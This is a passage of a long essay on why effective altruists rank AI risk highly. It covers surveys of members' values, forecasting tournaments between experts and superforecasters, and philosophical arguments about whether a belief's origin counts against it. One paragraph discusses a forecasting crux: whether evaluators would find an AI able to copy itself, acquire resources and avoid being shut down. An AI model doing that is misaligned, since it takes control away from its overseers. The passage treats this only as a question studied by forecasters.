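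The EA Survey's regressions did not include the attitude questions, so controlling for attitudes can't explain why their gender effects were weak. If attitudes account for most of the effect of gender, recruiting more women would barely change the movement's priorities as long as it kept attracting women who shared the men's attitudes.

However, a survey taken at one time can't establish that the attitudes came first. Someone might become worried about AI, start reading others who share that worry, and pick up longtermism from them. Comparing men and women with the same attitude would then also shrink the gender gap, even though the attitude had caused none of it.

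### How members differ from similar outsiders

Effective altruists hold unusual values even compared with demographically similar people. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 176 demographically similar members of the public and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. The effective altruists agreed more strongly than either other group that people should do the most good they can regardless of who benefits. They were also more willing to accept harm to a few people for the benefit of many, and they put less weight on family loyalty, returning favours and deferring to authority.

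The same participants took tests of reasoning and empathy, and the effective altruists generally showed greater reasoning ability than the public sample (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*). Effective altruists also seem to enjoy reasoning. *Personality traits associated with being involved in EA* reports that respondents to the 2018 EA Survey scored extremely highly on need for cognition, a measure of how much people like effortful thinking.

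These results give some support both to critics, who suspected that members had an unusual appetite for abstract argument, and to defenders, who believed that members were good at it. But Law and colleagues were studying generosity, so their results do not show whether the movement's best reasoners are the most worried about AI.

A scale developed by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and others allows a rough comparison between selection on values and selection on gender. It measures "expansive altruism", a willingness to use one's own time and money to help distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus", a willingness to choose whatever does the most good even when that feels uncomfortable. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022) report in *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* that, in two earlier samples, 81% of 226 effective altruists scored at least 5 out of 7 on both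 measures, compared with 14% of 534 Americans.

High scorers would have to be about 26 times as likely as other people to be members, by the rule for odds used earlier (81/19 divided by 14/86). Men made up 68.8% of survey respondents in 2024, so they would have to be only about 2.2 times as likely as everyone else to be members. Selection on values therefore looks much stronger than selection on gender. The figure of 26 is probably too high, because some members will have acquired these values after joining. The scale's designers also kept the questions that best predicted interest in effective altruism, which tends to exaggerate the difference between members and outsiders.

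### Personality and moral outlook

AE Studio, a company that does research on AI alignment, ran two surveys in 2024 that included about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. Compared with a general-population sample from an earlier study, both groups were more prone to negative emotion, more open to new ideas, more conscientious and more outgoing. Both cared little about tradition. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion, and the alignment researchers attached more importance to personal liberty.

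AE Studio reported no clear difference in anxiety between alignment researchers and effective altruists who work on other problems. If anxious people were drawn to worrying about AI, the alignment researchers should have been more anxious. The effective altruists were slightly more agreeable. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the effective altruist would be the more agreeable one about 59% of the time.

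Both samples consisted of volunteers who had seen a post on the EA Forum or LessWrong, and AE Studio donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. One participant later admitted that the donation had strongly motivated them, and doubted that they had done enough work in the field to count as an alignment researcher.

The answers about causes also differ from those in the EA Survey. The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed generally found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk, although they expected others in the movement to put AI first. Moss objected that larger samples of people working for the movement's organisations ranked AI risk above both. He also pointed out that calling a cause "promising" may differ from giving it priority. Such a large disagreement over a basic question is a reason for caution about the personality results, which come from the same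 volunteers.

### People who had not heard of effective altruism

Surveys of effective altruists can't separate the values people held before joining from those they learned afterward. Caviola and colleagues avoided most of this problem by surveying 938 students at New York University, only 7.4% of whom could clearly explain what effective altruism was. The students read a one-page introduction to it and rated how much they agreed.

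Agreement correlated with effectiveness-focus (0.34) and expansive altruism (0.29). It did not correlate significantly with gender, political orientation or scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. Students of the arts and humanities agreed slightly less than others. Values therefore predicted interest in the movement better than demographics did, and most of these students could not yet have learned those values from the movement.

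The same values were much more weakly linked to students' worry about AI. Later in the survey, the students read that some experts consider uncontrolled AI the biggest extinction risk and that making AI safe might be one of the most important global problems. On average, they rated the plausibility of this argument 3.9 out of 7. The correlation between agreeing with effective altruism and finding the argument plausible was only 0.15.

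A correlation of 0.15 produces little selection. If a movement admitted only the 10% of students who agreed most with the introduction, and both sets of answers followed a bell curve, the average admitted student would find the AI argument more plausible than about 60% of all students did. This difference is far too small to create a community in which 70% call AI risk a top or near-top priority. But the students read only a few sentences about AI, and people's values might affect their reactions more after months of study.

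The students also made three choices between policies, such as one that would certainly save 1,000 lives and one with a 50% chance of saving 10,000. Those who picked the options with higher expected value were no more likely than others to agree with effective altruism or to take existential risk seriously. This counts against the idea that people become concerned about AI risk because they favour expected-value reasoning, though three choices are a crude measure of that preference.

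Concern for the distant future is also much more common than membership in the movement. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) report that roughly a quarter of Americans strongly endorse longtermist beliefs. In the discussion of *EA Survey*, Moss mentioned unpublished research which found that other members of the public object to longtermism more because they doubt anyone could influence the far future than because they lack concern for future generations. Members may therefore differ from outsiders partly in their beliefs about what people can achieve, which are neither moral values nor estimates of the danger.

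### A high priority is not a high probability

After reading that some people put the total risk of extinction this century at one in six, 51% of the New York students estimated it at 10% or more. Nearly half of those students still did not consider reducing such risks a global priority. Their ranking of causes also depends on what they value and what they think can be done.

Imagine two donors who both put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 3%. Both also believe that $1 billion spent on malaria nets would save 200,000 lives. To compare this with spending the money on AI safety, they calculate:

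expected lives saved = risk × share of the risk removed × lives at stake

The first donor thinks $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, lowering it from 3% to 2.97%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 2.4 million lives in expectation, so this donor puts AI first. The second donor thinks the money would remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk, saving 24,000 lives in expectation, and so prefers nets.

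A difference in values could reverse the second donor's ranking. If this donor also counted a thousand future people for every person alive today, the expected number of lives saved would rise to 24 million. AI would then come first, even though the donor still put the risk at 3% and was still pessimistic about reducing it. The first donor reaches the same ranking without counting future people, which is one way members can give AI a high priority without agreeing that the long-term future matters most.

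Skills also matter when people choose careers. A programmer and a nurse might agree about the risk from AI and consider AI safety and global health equally valuable. But if the programmer would be five times as useful testing AI systems as running a health programme, and the reverse were true of the nurse, they should choose different work. The computer science majors whom Matthews mocked might therefore help most by working on AI, even if they were no more afraid of it than anyone else.

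The New York survey provides some evidence for this distinction. Students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more interested than others in a career reducing AI risk (a correlation of 0.23), but Caviola and colleagues found no robust link between what students studied and how plausible they found the argument about AI. Being suited to the work is a poor reason to rate AI risk highly in the EA Survey, however, because respondents there judge where the whole movement's resources should go.

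### When selecting for values would be a bias

A bird protection society attracts people who love birds. It would be biased if that love led its members to overestimate how quickly birds were dying out, but spending its money on birds is not in itself a sign of bias.

Evidence about AI cannot settle how much future people matter compared with people alive today. If effective altruism selects people who care a great deal about future generations, that may explain why they give AI risk priority over malaria, but it does not show that they are mistaken. Someone with different values can reject their ranking and still learn from their estimates of the risk.

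Selecting people for how they treat evidence is more worrying, because it can distort their estimates of the risk. Suppose a group's members each start with an estimate of 20% and then learn that most experts say 5%. Deferential people move most of the way to 5%, while independent-minded people stay near 20%. A movement that attracts independent-minded people will overestimate the risk if the experts are right, but will be closer to the truth if the experts are too complacent. Members' reluctance to defer, which is associated with higher ratings of AI risk, could therefore make their estimates either less or more accurate.

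Comfort with long shots is harder to classify. It can be just a preference about which gambles are worth taking, in which case it doesn't affect anyone's estimate of the danger. But people who are happy to act on a one-in-a-thousand chance may also be less careful to check whether the true figure is one in a million.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking members how high a priority AI risk should be and how likely they think a catastrophe is. If longtermists and other members gave similar probabilities but different priorities, selection on values would explain the ranking without casting doubt on the estimates. If the probabilities also differed, and the gap remained among people who knew the same evidence, the movement's values or habits of reasoning would probably be affecting members' estimates of the risk.

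## Whether differently selected groups agree when shown the same arguments

Effective altruists may find the case for AI risk convincing because they are comfortable with abstract reasoning and long shots, or because the case is good enough to convince anyone who studies it carefully. One way to find out which is to give the same arguments to people chosen for other reasons and see whether they reach the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run two projects of this kind.

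### A tournament of experts and superforecasters

The larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary by Hadshar and the institute, it included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-run predictions, for example about foreign elections or the price of gold. The experts worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general, and about 32 specialised in AI.

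Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts in private, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. Together they wrote more than five million words.

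Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also set aside money for people whose short-run forecasts proved accurate. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants for accuracy, so for the long-run questions they also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers, and could earn money for getting those right. In a separate trial with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-run questions as people paid for accuracy, and better than people with no such incentive. But this method works only if the superforecasters' own answers are good, which nobody has established for events 80 years away. The headline forecasts below are participants' own opinions, which they were not paid for.

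| Median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' median also fell slightly, so the narrowing came entirely from the drop in the experts' median. Karger put little weight on the narrowing. It was statistically significant only if participants' forecasts were independent, and they had spent months reading each other's. Growing public attention to AI safety at the time may also have reassured some of the experts.

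Dropout is another possible explanation. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), a commenter noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If five experts start with estimates of 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried then leave, the median falls from 6% to 3% although nobody has changed their mind. Karger doubted that dropouts had distorted the final figures much, because the people who stayed had hardly moved. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

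### How the two groups came to be there

The experts had much closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did. The organisers acknowledged that they had drawn heavily on the movement, and about 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The published results separate experts forecasting in their own field from other experts, but do not appear to separate people who had attended a meetup from those who had not. That comparison would show whether experts outside the movement gave forecasts closer to those of the superforecasters.

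Attendance alone could explain only a limited difference between the two groups. If people who had attended a meetup gave an average estimate of 10% and everyone else gave 2%, whichever group they were in, the experts' average would be 5.4% and the superforecasters' 2.7%, a twofold difference. Even if everyone who had not attended put the risk at zero, the ratio would only match that of the groups' attendance rates, 42% to 9%, or about 4.7. The actual ratio was about eight. This is only a rough check, since the published figures are medians, which can differ more sharply than averages, and the AI experts may have attended more often than the other experts. Attendance is also a crude measure, because someone who went to one meetup out of curiosity counts the same as someone who runs a local group.

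Selection also affected who took part. Three superforecasters told Karger that they weren't interested in participating because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most worried experts may have declined too, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the danger. If both happened often, the tournament understated how much the two populations disagree.

The commenter who noted the dropout rates also suspected that personality mattered. Superforecasters already see themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but it is odd for an expert with a demanding job to agree to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. The experts who agreed may be unusually open to odd ideas. The organisers could have tested this by giving everyone a personality questionnaire.

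### What they already agreed about

The experts and the superforecasters gave almost the same chance, about 0.004%, that something outside human control, such as an asteroid, would cause extinction by 2100, so the experts did not exaggerate every danger. People can estimate that risk from the historical record. The record is much less helpful for nuclear war, and there the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction was about seven times the superforecasters' (0.5% against 0.07%). The groups therefore disagreed most where they had the least data and had to rely on their general outlook.

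The two groups were also fairly close on how capable AI would become. The AI experts' median date for advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2 or 3% chance.

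Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. They may have seen civilisation as fragile in general, or they may have had specific reasons to link the risks, such as expecting AI to help terrorists design viruses.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The proposed explanation for the forecasts is that people look for evidence that supports their view, and do so more freely when no early result could prove them wrong. The overestimate is what we would expect from people who mostly talk to others who share their concern. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but this is weaker evidence against concern than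 it seems, because if most participants gave low estimates, anyone with a low estimate could predict well just by assuming that others agreed.

The quality of the debate varied. In one exchange Karger recalled, an expert cited the estimate in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Some discussions were excellent, while others reminded Karger of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. Participants complained that replies took a week or more and that they never got to know their mostly anonymous teammates. The tournament also covered dozens of questions, so few people had time to study AI in depth.

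### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute's second project, in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all given very low estimates in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement that also paid for the project.

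For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants in both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

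Misunderstanding does not explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that unworried AI experts often don't know the main ideas, but the sceptics here did know them and were still unconvinced. This is evidence against the view that sceptics only need to hear the case.

However, the project provides little evidence about how a typical careful outsider would respond. The organisers chose sceptics who had remained unworried through an earlier round of arguments, which excluded superforecasters who had been wavering. The concerned participants came from the opposite extreme. Each group also had only 11 people, so a couple of them could shift the median.

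### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They considered about 40, most of which would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

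The sceptics' own numbers show why the effect was so small. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase, but it would leave them far below the concerned group. If no such finding appeared, a consistent sceptic's estimate would hardly move, because:

0.1% ≈ (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × 0.09%)

So the sceptics expected to learn almost nothing from the question, although they would take a positive answer seriously. People may also be bad at predicting how they will react to events, and several surprises together could change their minds more than any single one.

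The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, but theoretical arguments mostly did not persuade them. The concerned participants were more willing to trust arguments with many logical steps. Critics of effective altruism had suspected this difference in reasoning, and here it separated people who had read the same material.

Both groups gave the most weight to their own side's opinion. The concerned participants expected to change their estimates most if AI alignment researchers changed theirs, and the sceptics expected to do so if superforecasters changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people assume that a trusted colleague who changes their mind must have learned something important, though a wish to fit in could have the same effect. In either case, people who join a community also come to follow certain people's judgement,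 which makes it harder for outsiders to persuade them.

### Where they still disagreed

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse over the next thousand years.

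They disagreed about how quickly such a danger would arrive. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but hold back from using it widely, for example because of regulation or cost. The concerned group gave this 4%.

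These numbers reflected two general views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

Several sceptics still found their own estimates alarming. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. Similarly, Hadshar reports that when tournament participants divided an extra $10,000 among existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI. This shows that effective altruists' priorities don't depend entirely on estimates that outsiders reject, though it doesn't show that superforecasters would put AI ahead of malaria, since they were choosing only among existential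 risks.

### Why shared arguments can leave people far apart

People who reason perfectly can still disagree after seeing the same evidence, because evidence only multiplies the odds each of them started with. Suppose one person thinks there is a 25% chance that AI is dangerous, and another thinks there is a 0.1% chance. Both then learn something that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The first person moves to 40% and the second to 0.2%, so the gap grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40. To bring the second person up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if the danger were real, and few arguments about events decades away are that strong.

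The participants had mostly heard the main arguments before the project began, so further discussion gave them little to update on. Differing outlooks are the most natural explanation for why they had responded to those arguments so differently in the first place, since the debates often came back to how fast the world changes and how far to trust a chain of reasoning. Loyalty to their own side could also have contributed, and one tournament participant wondered whether organising people into teams had made them stubborn.

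Participants held these outlooks before the project began, but perhaps not before they joined effective altruism. A concerned participant might have joined the movement already thinking of AI as a new species, or might have learned to think that way from other members. The project began too late to distinguish selection on entry from persuasion after joining.

The stalemate also doesn't show whose outlook is better. If upheavals come once a century, a forecaster who always predicts that the next decade will bring none will be right nine times out of ten, but will never warn of an upheaval. The comparison with extinct mammals has a different weakness, because humans design AI, whereas mammoths didn't design the humans who hunted them. The forecasts would look the same if people had chosen the sceptics' outlook because it was comfortable, or the concerned group's because it was exciting.

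### How the early forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the 172 questions in 2025, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

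| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress. The experts gave them probabilities between about two and four times as high as the superforecasters did. A factor of three or four in the experts' favour is more reasonable than the roughly 65 that comes from multiplying the four ratios together, because all four results reflect the same surge in the abilities of language models.

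The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have had special insight into AI, or they may just have expected rapid progress in everything and been right about AI.

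The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the scored questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers only near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended current trends. Their accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

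### Whether accuracy on AI progress should shift trust

The experts' views on how fast AI will advance now deserve more weight. Less concerned participants were more confident that the rapid gains from building larger models would tail off, but AI has continued to advance quickly since the 2025 scoring.

The implications for catastrophe are weaker. The chance of a catastrophe caused by powerful AI can be split into two parts:

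risk by 2100 = chance of powerful AI by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned group gave similar chances of powerful AI being developed, 90% and 88%. Dividing each group's final estimate of the risk by these chances gives the risk if powerful AI is developed, which is roughly 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20 ÷ 0.88). If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

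However, speed can affect the second part, because a faster arrival gives governments and researchers less time to prepare. Superforecasters in the tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when they assumed that AI would match human abilities or transform the economy by 2070. Quadrupling 0.38% gives about 1.5%, half of the experts' final figure. So a superforecaster who now expects AI to reach that level much sooner should be noticeably more worried, but would still have reasons to disagree with the experts.

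Accuracy did not correlate with long-term estimates of risk, but the institute measured accuracy on every kind of question, including hydrogen prices as well as AI. Accuracy on AI alone might be more closely linked to concern. However, Karger found that the participants most and least worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts about it, so the short-run results can't show which group is right.

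Some groups with excellent forecasting records give high estimates of AI risk. A commenter on the announcement of the tournament's results noted that Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, was among the best performers in a separate forecasting contest and was more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a handful of cases and that community ties might explain them. It is still unclear whether good forecasters outside these communities would be as worried if they spent as much time on the subject.

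### A fairer experiment

A better test would take people not selected for their views and randomly assign them different material. Each existing study has part of this design. AI Impacts' polls reached ordinary Americans but showed most of them only one short argument. The tournament gave participants months, but it included only people willing to spend that long on it.

Researchers could recruit a random sample of adults or, as the commenter on dropouts suggested, academics and doctoral students who work on other subjects and are just as short of time. Participants would first estimate the risk, rank causes and report how much they like abstract argument. Half would then spend perhaps 20 hours on the case for and against AI risk, with advocates on each side writing their own material and answering the other side's. The other half would spend the same time on an unrelated danger, to show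 how much people's answers change when they think about any disaster. Participants would not see each other's estimates until the end, and researchers would ask all the questions again a year later.

If the arguments persuade people in general, the average estimate should rise in the first half and stay up. If they persuade only certain people, those who like abstract argument should change their estimates much more than the others. If hardly anyone's estimate changes, the movement's concern probably depends heavily on who joins, or on something people get from membership but not from reading, such as friends who take the idea seriously.

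Measuring the result would be difficult, because a change in wording can move answers far more than a good argument would. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for forecasts, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the experts and the superforecasters. The researchers then showed the same people the true probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and the median fell to one in 30 million. In a later version that left out the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number offered. An experiment would need to use the same wording throughout, and to ask about priorities and choices as well as probabilities.

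The study would also have to be large. If estimates typically vary by 25 percentage points between people, it would need about 400 people in each half to detect a five-point difference between the halves, and about 1,600 in each half to detect a five-point difference in how strongly two types of people respond. If half of the participants dropped out, as half of the tournament's experts did, those who remained would be the people most willing to spend 20 hours on arguments about AI. Researchers would have to pay participants enough to stay, and keep collecting estimates from those who stopped reading.

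## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

If selection explains most of the agreement about AI among effective altruists, that agreement is weaker evidence for outsiders. A member also has to decide whether to revise her own belief. Suppose one member, Ruth, joined a university group to raise money for malaria nets. A friend took her to a reading group on AI, and she now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, up from 2%. She is fairly sure she would still say 2% if she had joined the choir instead. Philosophers disagree about whether realizing this should lower a person's confidence.

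### The genetic fallacy and debunking arguments

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and benzene molecules are in fact rings. Someone commits this fallacy if they say that AI must be safe because the people who fear it are young men who like science fiction.

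A debunking argument has the more modest conclusion that a belief is unjustified, because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives the example of someone who learns that she believes Portland is the capital of Maine only because of hypnosis. If the hypnotist had instead made her believe that the capital was Augusta, which it is, she would still have no good reason for her belief until she looked at a map.

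Applied to Ruth, the argument would go like this:

1. The community caused Ruth's belief about AI.
2. It would have caused that belief whether or not AI is dangerous.
3. So her belief is unjustified, unless she has other reasons for it.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because the reading group gave Ruth arguments, and a good argument can both cause a belief and justify it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with a case of this kind. White believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both part of the cause of his belief and his evidence for it. People who tell Ruth "you only believe that because you joined" are assuming that the cause of her belief is not also evidence for it.

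### Oxford and Harvard

Much of the recent debate starts from a story that the political philosopher G. A. Cohen told about himself in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000). In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because leaving Montreal for Europe sounded more exciting. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true just because of what their words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried", from other truths. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, had argued that there were no analytic truths. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided that they were bad. But he noticed that most Harvard-trained philosophers of his generation agreed with Quine, and he couldn't believe that this was a coincidence. He concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

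Cohen turned the worry into an argument with three premises. First, it is irrational to hold a belief over a rival one when you know you have no good reason to prefer it. Second, you have no good reason to prefer it unless you can justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival belief. Third, people can often see that their upbringing or education, rather than better grounds, explains why they believe one thing and others believe another. Together, the premises imply that a great many religious, political and philosophical beliefs are irrational.

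Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, and he went on believing in the distinction. Boot's *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay that borrows Cohen's title, argues that the argument is fallacious. Either way, the argument doesn't condemn everything that people learn from others. Cohen's counterexample is a person whose parents taught her that the Earth is round. She would have believed it was flat if she had grown up among flat-earthers, but she can reasonably say that her grounds are better than theirs. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a philosopher's blog post about Cohen's case, argues similarly that if someone learns that the other school's reasons are just as weighty, and that each side merely knows its own reasons better, this should undermine the belief at once.

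So it matters whom Ruth compares herself with. If she had joined the choir, she would never have heard the case for AI risk, so the real Ruth can say that she has considered more. That reply doesn't work against the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's second project, who, roughly like the Harvard philosophers in Cohen's case, knew the arguments well and still rejected them.

Ruth might answer that her community understands the case for AI risk more deeply than any outsider does. Cohen considered this reply and rejected it, because although Oxford probably did offer a deeper case for the distinction, Harvard presumably offered an equally deep case against it. An equally deep sceptical case about AI risk may not exist yet, since Sempere complained that no community had put comparable work into one. But Ruth can't assume that nobody could build it.

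### Whether the real problem is disagreement

According to Vavova, White argues that facts about the origin of a belief do not by themselves count against it. Cohen should be troubled that intelligent, well-informed people at Harvard disagree with him, and his own history only draws his attention to them. On this view, Ruth can ignore the choir and should ask how many thoughtful people have studied the case and rejected it. She would have to ask that even if she had worked everything out alone in a library.

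Vavova replies that a bad influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator brainwashed everyone in a country, its people would all agree, but each would have reason to doubt their beliefs if they learned about the brainwashing. She argues that disagreement and suspicious origins are both signs of possible error, and that either can exist without the other. They can also point to different kinds of error. When two people add up a bill and get different totals, one of them has probably just made a slip, whereas a suspicious origin usually points to something more systematic, such as bias.

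Vavova's reply matters for effective altruism because its members agree with one another so much. If Ruth looked only for disagreement, and mainly among her friends, she would find little reason to doubt her belief.

### When the evidence permits more than one answer

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) offers more comfort to people in Ruth's position. It defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. For example, palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call most of them irrational. They may weigh simplicity, explanatory power and other virtues differently. White rejects permissivism, and has compared forming a belief in such a case to swallowing a pill that makes you believe one thing or its opposite at random.

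To work out what is worrying about irrelevant influences, Schoenfield imagines a student who solves a logic problem and then learns that her teacher flipped a coin to decide whether to drug her coffee. The drug makes people reason badly. The student should obviously become less confident, and two principles could explain why. Both tell her to set aside her reasoning about the problem itself and ask how likely someone in her situation was to go wrong:

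- **Rational Independence:** reduce confidence if there was a significant chance of ending up with an *irrational* belief.
- **Truth Independence:** reduce confidence if there was a significant chance of ending up with a *false* belief.

Truth Independence and Rational Independence have different implications when the evidence permits two rational answers. Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational caveman who thinks about God with no parents, teachers or drugs to influence him. He becomes a believer, but he recognises that someone else could rationally become an atheist on the same evidence. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds for expecting his answer to be the true one. Under Truth Independence, he would therefore have to give up his belief, although nothing improper influenced him. Schoenfield concludes that permissivists, who think the same evidence can rationally support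 different beliefs, should reject Truth Independence and keep Rational Independence. Under Rational Independence, a person whose community taught her one of several rational ways of weighing evidence can keep her belief after learning where it came from.

If the evidence about AI permits both 20% and 0.1%, Ruth could keep her estimate on these grounds. But Schoenfield is less confident about beliefs people form later in life. Someone who grows up religious builds the rest of her outlook around her faith, so the two probably fit together. A graduate student already has standards of reasoning when she arrives, and the school may push her into a belief that violates them. Effective altruists are more like the graduate student, since they usually get involved as adults.

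Ruth chose malaria nets because trials had shown they work. If she normally ignores causes without such evidence, a belief that depends on several steps of argument about future machines may conflict with her own standards. She might answer that nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe, and that she has never demanded trials for dangers such as nuclear war. If that is true, the conflict disappears. But if she first thought of the exception in the reading group, she has more reason to be suspicious.

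Permissivism gives sceptics the same protection. It also concerns only whether a person is reasonable. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know whether the risk is closer to 20% or 0.1%, and learning that both estimates are rational doesn't help it decide.

### Evidence of having gone wrong

Vavova proposes asking whether people have evidence that an influence misled them. She imagines someone who takes part in an experiment, reads some data on pet therapy and becomes convinced that it helps chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then write to say that hidden images in a video had primed half the participants to read the data that way, but they won't say which half. The participant can't reply, "Pet therapy does work, and I believe that it works, so luckily I wasn't primed." That reply relies on the belief that the letter has called into question.

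Before the letter, the participant knew only that priming was possible, as it is for everyone, but the letter put the chance at 50%. Vavova bases a principle on this difference. It says that people should revise their confidence in a belief, as far as they can, to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An "independent" reason can't depend on the belief or on the arguments for it. Being "mistaken" includes being biased, overconfident or unreliable as well as being wrong.

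Vavova contrasts this with a stricter principle, under which people must lower their confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. White was suspicious of such demands because they lead to general scepticism. Nobody can show that their whole way of thinking is reliable without using it. The stricter principle would leave almost nobody with a firm opinion about AI, since nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether a new kind of intelligence will destroy civilisation.

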